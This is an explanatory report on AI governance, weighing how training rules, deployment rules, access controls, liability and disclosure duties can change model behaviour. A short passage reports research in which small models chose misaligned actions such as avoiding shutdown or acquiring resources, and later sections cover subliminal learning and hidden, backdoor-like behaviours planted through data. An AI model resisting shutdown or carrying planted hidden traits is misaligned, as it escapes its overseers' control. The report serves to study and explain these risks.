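# Which governance instruments can change how an AI model behaves, beyond publishing its code, data and weights

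## How a model's behaviour is produced, and where a rule can act on it

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, contracts and company policies that steer how people build and use AI. Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text, answer questions and produce code on request. To influence these models, governments can require developers to publish information or test models before release, limit who may use a model, prohibit certain outputs, make developers pay for harm, or buy only from suppliers that meet a standard.

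Some policies require or reward publishing a model's training code, datasets and weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Publication lets outsiders inspect and reuse a model. It may or may not also change the model's behaviour, meaning what the model outputs or does across the requests it receives, including how often it refuses or errs. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how behaviour is produced.

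### From training data to an answer

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and removing duplicates, personal data and material they do not want the model to learn from. In pre-training, they feed this text to a neural network and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it predicts the next fragment of text more accurately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

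After pre-training, developers shape a model's behaviour through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller dataset, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, using human ratings or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent combination of these methods. Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pre-training text, trained a separate copy of the base model on safety data, and then merged what that copy had learned with the skills of a second copy trained for general ability.

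Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Pre-training also shapes behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a fairly small model whose pre-training text differed only in what it contained about AI systems. Each version was given scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%, and adding about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well lowered it to 9%. A gap remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest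 and harmless conduct, the rates were 34% for the ordinary version and 9% for the one with the added documents. These were multiple-choice answers from small models, so they are better evidence that data selection matters than of how much it would matter in a commercial product.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The operator can still change its answers within minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. On 14 May 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Grok's replies to unrelated questions then included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

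Operators also put filters around the model. An input filter can stop a request before the model processes it, and an output filter can block or replace an answer afterwards. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, report that journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced with a refusal, presumably by an output filter. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 running on private machines still refused or gave stock official answers on Chinese political topics, so part of its censorship is in the weights. According to Lin, the official DeepSeek app adds server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite replies. The same weights can therefore behave differently depending on who runs them.

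Finally, the answer depends on the wording, language and context of the user's request. Even the same request can produce different answers, because the software usually picks each fragment of text at random from a range of likely ones.

### What publication leaves unchanged

A short notation keeps these ingredients apart. Write the behaviour of a model as

p(y | x, c, θ)

which is the probability of output y given the request x, the operator's system prompt and filters c, and the weights θ. The weights are themselves the product of the data D, the training code K and the training settings s, so θ = T(D, K, s), where T stands for the whole training process. To get an overall error rate, take the probability of a bad output for each kind of request, multiply it by that request's share of all requests, and add up the results.

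Publishing a model's data, code or weights does not in itself change how the model behaves. With the same request, prompt, filters and weights, the range of likely answers is the same before and after publication. Changing behaviour takes a further step, in which someone reads the material and finds a fault, tests the model, sues, switches to another supplier or retrains the model. That step can come before publication if a developer cleans up its data because it expects people to read it, and this is one way the disclosure duties in the European Union and California might work.

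Grok's history illustrates the dependence on a second step. After the May incident, xAI began publishing its system prompts and, in a statement carried by IT-Online, promised that the public could review and comment on every change. The Decoder (2025) later reported that xAI had reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses. Publishing the prompts had not prevented the bad edit. xAI's edits to the system prompt changed Grok's answers in both directions.

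*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a method in which a forecaster examines a fine-tuning dataset before training and predicts the misbehaviour it will cause. A classifier then uses the prediction to remove problematic examples. On a real post-training dataset, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, though an ordinary classifier did equally well on one of them. The benefit came from removing examples before training, which a developer can do privately because it already holds the data. If the data is published, outside readers may notice things the developer missed, but they cannot make it act on them.

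### Open-weight and fully open models

Discussions of openness often confuse open-weight models with fully open ones. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public; Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are examples. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues use "fully open" more narrowly, only for releases without restrictions on use.

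*Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a fully open release. Its developers published the final weights, intermediate versions from several points in training, the training and evaluation code, and a list that lets anyone download and audit the datasets. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the final models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, which includes saved weights from every major stage of training.

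An open-weight release publishes the weights θ, and a fully open one also publishes the data D and the code K. The choice makes no difference to someone typing a question into the developer's own chatbot, but it affects what outsiders can do next. With the weights alone, they can test the model and fine-tune a copy. If they also have the data and code, they can look for the source of a behaviour or, if they can afford the computing, repeat the training with something changed. *Instella* (2025) notes that when developers withhold the data, outsiders cannot reproduce the model and have trouble checking whether test questions leaked into its training.

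Outsiders can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, but only in the copies they retrain. Lin describes independent groups that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused, which produced variants that refuse fewer political questions. The weights in DeepSeek's own app did not change, so its users gain nothing unless they switch to a variant or DeepSeek adopts the change. Others can use the same freedom to remove safeguards, the measures that stop harmful outputs, and a developer cannot recall weights once they are public.

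### Sorting the instruments

Rules about training act on θ. A regulator might, for instance, require developers to exclude certain data or to train a model to refuse certain requests. Behavioural testing means putting chosen requests to a model and scoring what it does. Like publication, a test changes none of the terms by itself, but it affects θ when the developer uses the result to retrain the model and then tests it again. A pass mark, the score a model must reach before anyone may offer it, gives the developer a reason to do this. An evaluation requirement without a pass mark obliges someone to test but may not require any particular response to the result.

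Rules about deployment act on c. They can require a filter, a warning or an instruction in the system prompt, and operators can comply quickly. Ball and Hackemann compare the points of control by the resources they need and the depth of their effects. Filtering pre-training data needs access to the whole training pipeline and very large computing resources, but its effects are fundamental. Post-training needs fewer resources and its effects last, though attackers can undo some of them. Prompts and filters need few resources and are easy to change, but their effects are superficial. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because a person who runs the weights at home can leave out the developer's c. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for Chinese models, after finding error messages on sensitive questions that suggest a filter on the server.

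Access controls act on the input x by limiting who can send requests and what kinds they can send. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide an access decision into three choices: which part of the model to offer, what people may do with it (query it, inspect it, fine-tune it) and which group gets permission. An access control can also determine which weights a person can use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could offer the public a model trained without dangerous material and keep a fully capable version for trusted users.

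Liability and government purchasing affect the terms only indirectly, by changing what the developer stands to lose or gain. The developer then decides whether to change θ, c or nothing. Bans on outputs mostly work the same way, since a ban has no effect on a model until someone builds it into the weights or a filter.

### Capability and disposition

A rule can also fail because it targets the wrong property. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, what a system can do, from a propensity, what it tends to do, which this report calls a disposition. A model may be able to write a convincing scam email but nearly always refuse. Another may be able to recognise that it lacks the information for an answer but guess anyway.

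The two behave differently under measurement. More capability never hurts performance on a task, whereas a disposition can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one the last, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. The paper models success on such a task as

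P(success) = A · σ(a(t − l)) · σ(a(u − t))

where t is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the edges of the acceptable band, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the peak to 1. The researchers used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other. They found that capabilities and dispositions together predicted performance better than either did alone.

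A regulator therefore cannot use a capability test in place of a test of disposition, or the reverse. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers both. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must look beyond capabilities to tendencies such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact).

### An invented example: the unsafe dose

Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about medicines and gives an unsafe dose in 2 of every 100 answers. Suppose also that 10 of those 100 questions are about children, and that both unsafe answers are to those 10. The error rate is then 0.2 for questions about children and zero for the other 90, or 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02 overall.

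If the company publishes its data, code and weights, the figure stays at 2 in 100. If an outside pharmacist then finds a faulty dosing table in the data, and the company corrects it and retrains the model, θ changes. If that halves the error rate on children's questions, the total drops to 1 in 100. A system prompt telling the model to decline every question about children's doses would bring the total to zero at once, but users would also lose eight correct answers. An output filter that caught half of the unsafe doses would bring it to 1 in 100, and would probably block some safe answers. Restricting children's questions to verified pharmacists would protect parents from the error, but the pharmacists would still get an unsafe dose in answer to 2 of every 10 such questions.

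The right fix depends on the cause. If the model gives the correct dose once it has the child's weight, it is capable of the task but tends to answer without asking for the weight. Fine-tuning or a line in the system prompt might fix that. If it gets the dose wrong even with the child's weight, it needs better information, either in training or alongside the request. Lin cites a test in which supplying retrieved documents improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 33 to 49% without changing the model's weights.

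| Instrument | Acts on | What has to happen before the 2 in 100 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | No term directly | An outsider finds the cause, and the company repairs it |
| Training rule | θ | The company corrects the dosing data or fine-tunes on checked answers |
| Evaluation requirement | No term directly | The test covers children's doses, and the company acts on the result |
| Pass mark | θ or c | The limit is below 2 in 100, and a regulator can keep the chatbot off the market |
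| Deployment rule | c | A prompt or filter stops unsafe doses |
| Access control | x | Fewer children's questions reach the model |
| Ban on unsafe doses | Incentives | Regulators detect breaches, and penalties exceed the cost of repair |
| Liability | Incentives | Patients can prove harm, and expected payouts exceed the cost of repair |
| Government purchasing | Incentives | Hospitals put a maximum error rate in the contract, check it, and buy enough to matter |

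Most of these routes also need someone who can tell an unsafe dose from a safe one, which is difficult. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls, for whom the blood thinner warfarin might prevent a stroke or cause internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor would need time to judge a chatbot's answer about her.

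## What published code, data and weights reveal about behaviour

Publishing a model doesn't change its behaviour, but it might let outsiders predict it. If a pharmacist could tell from the published material that a chatbot would recommend unsafe doses for children, a regulator could intervene before anyone took one. In the notation above, the outsider has the training code K, the data D or the weights θ, and wants to predict the model's likely outputs for requests nobody has made yet.

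### Reading the code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the computer systems that approve loans, grant visas and pick taxpayers for audit are fair.

Publishing code is insufficient partly because even experts struggle to work out from it what a program will do. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in open-source internet security software, came from a common programming error. Anyone could read the code, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. A program's behaviour may also depend on the other software on the machine or even the time of day. Someone refused a loan cannot tell from the published rule whether the lender applied it.

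On this view, disclosure is often unnecessary because engineers can design a system to produce evidence of its own compliance. Before making any decisions, an agency can record its rule in a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It can later prove that it applied that rule without fully revealing it. Kroll and colleagues show how the US State Department could rebuild its visa lottery this way.

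Code reveals even less about the behaviour of learned models. Kroll and colleagues noted that, in machine learning, the code exposes only the learning method, not the rule the system learns from the data. A language model's training code contains instructions for loading text and adjusting weights, but nothing about warfarin or children's doses. The models that Tice and colleagues compared behaved very differently solely because of their pre-training text, so a reader with only the code that adjusted the weights could not have told them apart.

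The claim that disclosure is unnecessary applies less well to chatbots. The techniques that Kroll and colleagues recommend check whether a program followed a stated rule, but for most requests to a chatbot, nobody has written a rule precise enough to check. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model exist but require too many resources to be practical. The remaining option is behavioural testing, which doesn't require access to the code, but Kroll and colleagues warn that a tester can try only some of the possible inputs and cannot be certain about the rest.

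Publishing code is still useful because the training pipeline is largely ordinary software, which reviewers can check for bugs and malicious scripts. Zingg and colleagues add that regulators can use the code to check whether a developer took enough care to remove hazardous text. A reader who finds a filter for such text has reason to expect the model to contain less information on that subject, but can't tell from the code how much less.

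### Reading the data

Data should be more informative, because the model's knowledge comes from it. The EU AI Act applies this reasoning to high-risk uses such as health care, requiring datasets that are sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, because the developer makes further choices during training.

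The simplest such choice is to count some examples more than others. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise a total error

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i and wᵢ is the importance that the developer gives to that example. Suppose a dataset holds 900 answers about adult doses and 100 about children's. If every wᵢ is 1, adults supply 90% of the examples that count. If the developer sets wᵢ to 9 for the children's answers, the two groups count equally, even though the dataset is as lopsided as before. The reverse can happen too. A developer could start from 500 answers of each kind and then fine-tune the model on adult cases alone, which might undo much of the balance.

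Someone who has only the dataset cannot see these importance values, which are in the training code K or the settings s. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can also reweight through the design of the training algorithm, which no current transparency requirement covers. Even for someone who has the values, the only dependable way to determine their effect on the finished model is to run the training and test the result.

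The size of the training data is a further obstacle. Apertus 1.0, the predecessor of the Swiss model described earlier, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need tens of thousands of years to read them all. Software can search that much text for a known phrase or a known kind of fault. But according to Zingg and colleagues, neither people nor automated tools can currently inspect the data of the largest models closely enough to find vulnerabilities effectively, and a few documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

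Reading the data works better for fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller. The forecasting method in *Alignment Forecasting*, covered above, predicted misbehaviour from such datasets well enough to improve the models. But it can only work when the examples contain some visible sign of the behaviour they will produce.

### A preference carried by numbers

That condition does not always hold. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions the trait. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They then removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

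Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a block of original weights W₀, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices and limits how much the addition can express, while α sets the addition's strength. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They generated 10,000 valid number lists for each dataset, usually made six datasets per setting, and varied the rank. They asked each student 50 differently worded questions, collected 100 answers to each, and counted how many contained the animal's name.

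Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of answers contained "wolf". The table shows the share after fine-tuning on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with Qwen's default system prompt used during training.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
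| The same text naming ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

With matching prompts, the preference rose to 50.4% at rank 32 and was weaker at much higher or lower ranks. Without the system prompt at test time, it fell to about 13%. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Preferences for some animals, such as the dolphin, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in the prompt raised the peak for wolves to 75.8%.

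The reply makes subliminal learning look much less dangerous as a way for traits to spread, at least in open-weight models. It leaves the question open for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect strong and consistent. They fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how it works. If it did, outsiders could test Nief and colleagues' explanation there, which is a modest argument for publishing training methods.

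Nobody could have found the wolf by reading the numbers. Lists made in the same way produced a share between 1% and 50%, depending on the rank, and about 13% once the prompt was removed. The rank is part of the training settings s and the prompt is part of the deployment conditions c, so someone trying to predict behaviour from the dataset sees neither.

Both sets of experiments deliberately planted a strong preference and trained the student on little else, and most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, so the two papers do not show that hidden traits are common in ordinary datasets. A record of the data's origin would have revealed the preference, since it would have stated that a model told to love wolves wrote the numbers. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, suggests that such records could help researchers tie a bias to particular data and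 separate it from bias that the training procedure introduced. A record of origin may be more useful than the data itself, particularly for synthetic text.

### Reading the weights

A model's weights, the request and the deployment conditions together determine the probability of every answer, but nobody can yet reliably predict those answers by inspecting the weights. Zingg and colleagues write that weights have no clear semantic link to behaviour, and that it is currently infeasible to trace a clear line from data and weights to what a model will do. Researchers have had some success building detectors for particular faults, but these often fail when the fault does not depend on a trigger phrase. Theoretical work also suggests that a developer could plant some hidden behaviours that no inspection of the weights would find.

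Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on only while the model was processing the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, and most of the preference for cats or eagles came back. When the addition was on everywhere except at that word, most of the preference disappeared. They needed the weights to trace the behaviour this precisely, but they also knew which animal to look for because they had planted the preference themselves. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model does not know which preferences to look for.

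A more practical use of the weights is to run them. Users of a company's online service have to trust that it is serving the advertised model and will not change it without telling them. People who download the weights can confirm that they have the right file, keep that version, and ask it as many questions as their computing budget allows. This makes behavioural testing easier to do and repeat. These tests measure behaviour instead of predicting it from the file, but they leave out any prompts and filters an operator adds in its own product.

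### Whether the published material matches the model

A reader who could interpret the code, data and weights would still need to know that this code and data produced these weights. With ordinary software, a user can rebuild a program from its published code and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed copy. Zingg and colleagues find no practical equivalent for large models. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training, and those that did would almost certainly get slightly different weights.

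The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more figures, but different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and training involves an enormous number of additions.

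Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the problem for one small model. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that makes different kinds of chip add in the same order and round in the same way. It also fixed the order in which the model saw its training text. They published a copy of the model for every 100 steps of pre-training and a digital fingerprint of each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare fingerprints, and many volunteers could together check the whole run.

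The method made training about five times as expensive as a standard, well-optimised run. Partly for that reason, the company trained Open-1B on roughly a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks. Zingg and colleagues report that an earlier method of verifiable training also works at this size but is not yet practical for the largest models.

The audit proposed by Donaghy and colleagues lets an auditor be certain which text and which calculations produced the weights, and rule out undisclosed data. They acknowledge that it does not remove biases, but they go too far in writing that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. Working out what the model learned from the text is a separate problem, and the wolf experiments show how hard it can be.

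### What full openness makes possible

The case for full openness is stronger when a reader wants to trace a model's answer back to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of fully open models from the research institute Ai2. The tool highlights passages in a reply that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches several trillion tokens in real time, including the data used in post-training. A pharmacist who saw a wrong dose in a reply might find the web page with the error within minutes, which would be impossible if the developer had published only the weights.

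A match shows where the model may have learned a phrase, but it is not proof, because the model may have learned the phrase elsewhere or drawn on many documents at once. Shen and colleagues also cite work in which models produced specific passages word for word, even though those passages were not in their training data. Finding the source does not repair the model either. According to Zingg and colleagues, light fine-tuning is unreliable and sometimes only hides a fault better, and retraining from scratch is expensive.

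Open data also helps people judge test scores. A model that saw the test questions during training may score well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure, and anyone with the dataset can search it for those questions. Shen and colleagues consider it enough for this check if outsiders can ask whether a given document is in the data, even without full publication, although somebody then needs access to the data to confirm that the replies are true. Checking whether a dataset represents a population requires more access, either to a large random sample or to the whole dataset.

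Researchers can also repeat a training run with one change to the data, which is the most direct way to learn how data affects behaviour. Tice and colleagues made their comparison this way. A developer can run such experiments in private, but publishing the data and code lets people with other questions, or less to lose from the answers, run them too.

Money limits who can replicate a model. In a 2024 *Nature* article on why "open" AI systems are actually closed, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accepted that the most open releases allow some oversight and let people experiment with existing models. But they argued that policymakers had based their expectations on open-source software, where a volunteer needs little more than a laptop. A few companies still control the computing power, data and labour needed to build a large model, and openness alone does not change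 that. Most outside replication therefore involves small models, which may behave differently from the commercial products people use.

### Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, is an example of what a reader can learn when almost everything about a model is public. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led the project, which produced models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Besides the material listed earlier, the team published 3.7 million fine-tuning examples, the comparisons it used to teach the models which answers to prefer, and a charter of the principles the models are meant to follow. It also released copies of the models from several stages of post-training, so outsiders can test at which stage a behaviour appeared.

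The technical report *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that the team found by reading training data. In one public dataset meant to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, some sample answers refused harmless requests and others complied with dangerous ones. The team had another model rewrite the answers and a third check them. In a different dataset, some answers still named EuroLLM, the model the data was originally used for, so the team had those rewritten too. An outsider who read the same files carefully could have predicted both faults in a model trained on them.

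Other effects could not be seen by reading the training data. Late in pre-training, the team added a small share of data written as instructions and answers, which improved mathematics, coding and instruction following. Repeating that data five times raised benchmark scores again but made safety behaviour worse, because the model overfitted to the few examples of refusals. Both runs used the same documents and differed in how often the instruction data was repeated.

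In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models on worked reasoning as well as final answers. With the models' reasoning mode switched on, this raised scores on mathematics tests by 7 to 18 points but lowered scores on instruction following by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the models' reasoning degenerated into repetition. These effects would have been hard to predict from the examples, and the team found them by training and testing the models.

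Readers may also need the code to interpret the data. The training procedure skips a random subset of the tokens that the model would otherwise learn to predict, to keep the model from memorising passages word for word. A copyright holder who finds a book in the dataset therefore cannot conclude that the model will recite it.

A published recipe may also differ from what happened in training. The team abandoned its first attempt to train the smaller model, in which the high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code had dropped out of the text mixture unnoticed. Staff had stored the files in various personal directories without a single list, and the launch scripts found only some of them. The model's text skills declined, but the missing data may not be the only cause, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was also too high in that run. Training of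 the larger model later stopped before it had used all of the planned image and audio data. Predictions based on the planned mixture would have overestimated how well it handled images and sound.

Xu and colleagues describe a fault that surfaced only in the model's output. The pre-trained model sometimes responded to a picture with odd instructions, or described unrelated pictures using the same template. The team traced this to a public set of image captions, some of which still contained pieces of the prompt used to generate them. Automated checks on the whole dataset had missed these fragments. The team now recommends searching for them explicitly and having people read samples of the model's output.

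## Whether disclosure duties change what developers do

A disclosure duty (a legal obligation to publish information about a model or its training) might lead developers to build better models, even though published code and data rarely let outsiders predict a model's answers. A company that has to describe its data in public may fix its model to avoid losing customers or being sued.

A disclosure duty can change a model's behavior through five steps. A legislature or regulator writes a duty that covers the relevant information. The developer publishes that information accurately. Someone reads it and understands what it implies about the model. That reader can do something the developer will notice, such as suing or switching to a competitor. Finally, the developer decides it would rather change the model than put up with the reaction.

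For disclosure to fix the invented company's chatbot, which gives unsafe doses for children, the law would have to require details of the dosing data, the company would have to give them truthfully, a pharmacist would have to spot the faulty table, and hospitals would have to threaten to cancel their contracts. Even then, the company would probably keep the faulty model if retraining cost €200,000 and it would lose only €150,000 in profit from those contracts.

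Let p₁ to p₅ be the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the duty changes the model by this route is then

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅

If every step has an 80% chance, P is about 33%. If one of them drops to 5%, P falls to about 2%, and raising the other four to 100% would bring it only to 5%. Cleaning up data in advance also depends on the later steps, because a developer has little reason to do it unless it expects a reaction.

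Shen and colleagues sort the failures of data transparency policy into three gaps. The specification gap is between a policy's aims and the information it requires developers to publish. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and what authorities can enforce. The impact gap is between the published information and any change in what developers do.

### What the duties ask for

The two main duties to describe training data come from California's AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The EU provision requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content using an official template.

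Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of data disclosure and work out which of them each policy aim would need.

| Level | What outsiders get | An aim it could serve | Whether either law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the dataset, such as its sources, size and cleaning | Avoiding products trained on personal data | Mostly |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain, such as who collected the data and under what licence | Checking that the developer respected licences | Partly |
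| 2a | An answer to whether a given document is in the data | Finding out whether the developer used one's own book | No |
| 2b | Part of the data, or the instructions for generating it | Checking whether the data represents a population, if the sample is large and random | Only indirectly, where a summary names a public dataset that anyone can download |
| 2c | The whole dataset | Checking the same thing without relying on a sample | No |

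AB 2013 only requires developers to describe their datasets in a high-level summary, and it does not define how detailed that summary must be. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 required items, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, any cleaning, any use of synthetic data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information.

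According to Shen and colleagues, one legislative committee had expected data transparency to reduce bias and hallucinations as well as privacy and copyright problems. An earlier version of the bill would have required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that this would expose trade secrets, legislators settled for a high-level summary and allowed general ranges instead of exact counts. A company could complete all 12 items without revealing anything about whether its chatbot gives correct doses for children.

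The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to cover every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, name the large public datasets they used, and identify the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they ran. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers of open-weight models must publish the summary too.

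However, the template does not require the exact mix of sources, and it asks for the amount of each type of data only in three broad ranges. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in the same range as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The mix can greatly affect behaviour. The Apertus team made its model less safe by repeating the same instruction data five times, and a summary at this level of detail would look the same with or without the repetition.

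That criticism is weaker against the EU rule than against AB 2013, because the Commission designed the summary mainly to help people exercise legal rights, above all copyright. The Commission discusses model behaviour in only a few places in its notice. It says that companies building on a model could check whether its data is diverse and take steps against discrimination, and that information about the removal of illegal content should reduce the risk that the model reproduces it. The summary could therefore achieve its main purpose without making any chatbot more accurate.

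Even for copyright, the disclosure is not specific enough to show an author whether a developer used her book. The notice only recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain.

### Who checks, and what companies have published

Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model. Shen and colleagues point to the record of those labels in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped randomly sampling labels, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

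Claims about AI training data are harder to check than claims about food. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can tell from a finished model whether the developer licensed the news articles it was trained on. Shen and colleagues add that the FDA has many expert scientists, while government agencies have few or no AI experts.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The most likely route to enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would find it harder to sue, because they must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, rather than because it used their work. They also cannot collect the penalties. An honest disclosure could help a copyright holder bring a much larger claim, so a developer may rationally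 prefer to risk the penalties.

Under the EU rule, a provider that fails to publish a summary faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A developer would have to commit well over 100,000 violations in California to owe a similar sum. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rule, can also demand documents and corrections. But it does not check whether a provider used particular works, and Maynard notes that nobody routinely audits the summaries or keeps an official register of them.

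Companies' first disclosures under California's law gave little detail. OpenAI posted a short document with general descriptions, and Google published a brief statement covering generative AI services from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how models are trained. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels speech.

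In Europe, the duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Most large companies seem to have used the delay to put off complying. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data behind their newest models, a short passage from each. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found five summaries that followed the template, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). In March, Blankvoort and colleagues reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none, although small open-source teams had published theirs.

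The number of public summaries rose as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and 46 models still lack a summary that they appear to need. Developers also released many models in that time, so the threat of fines does not explain the whole increase. Still, companies that had published a few sentences in 2025 were filling in the template in 2026.

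Developers have not filled in their summaries very well. The researchers grade each summary for transparency (whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The summary for the Swiss team's first Apertus model got an A and an A+. A model whose summary gets an A+ may still give wrong answers, because the grades cover only the documents.

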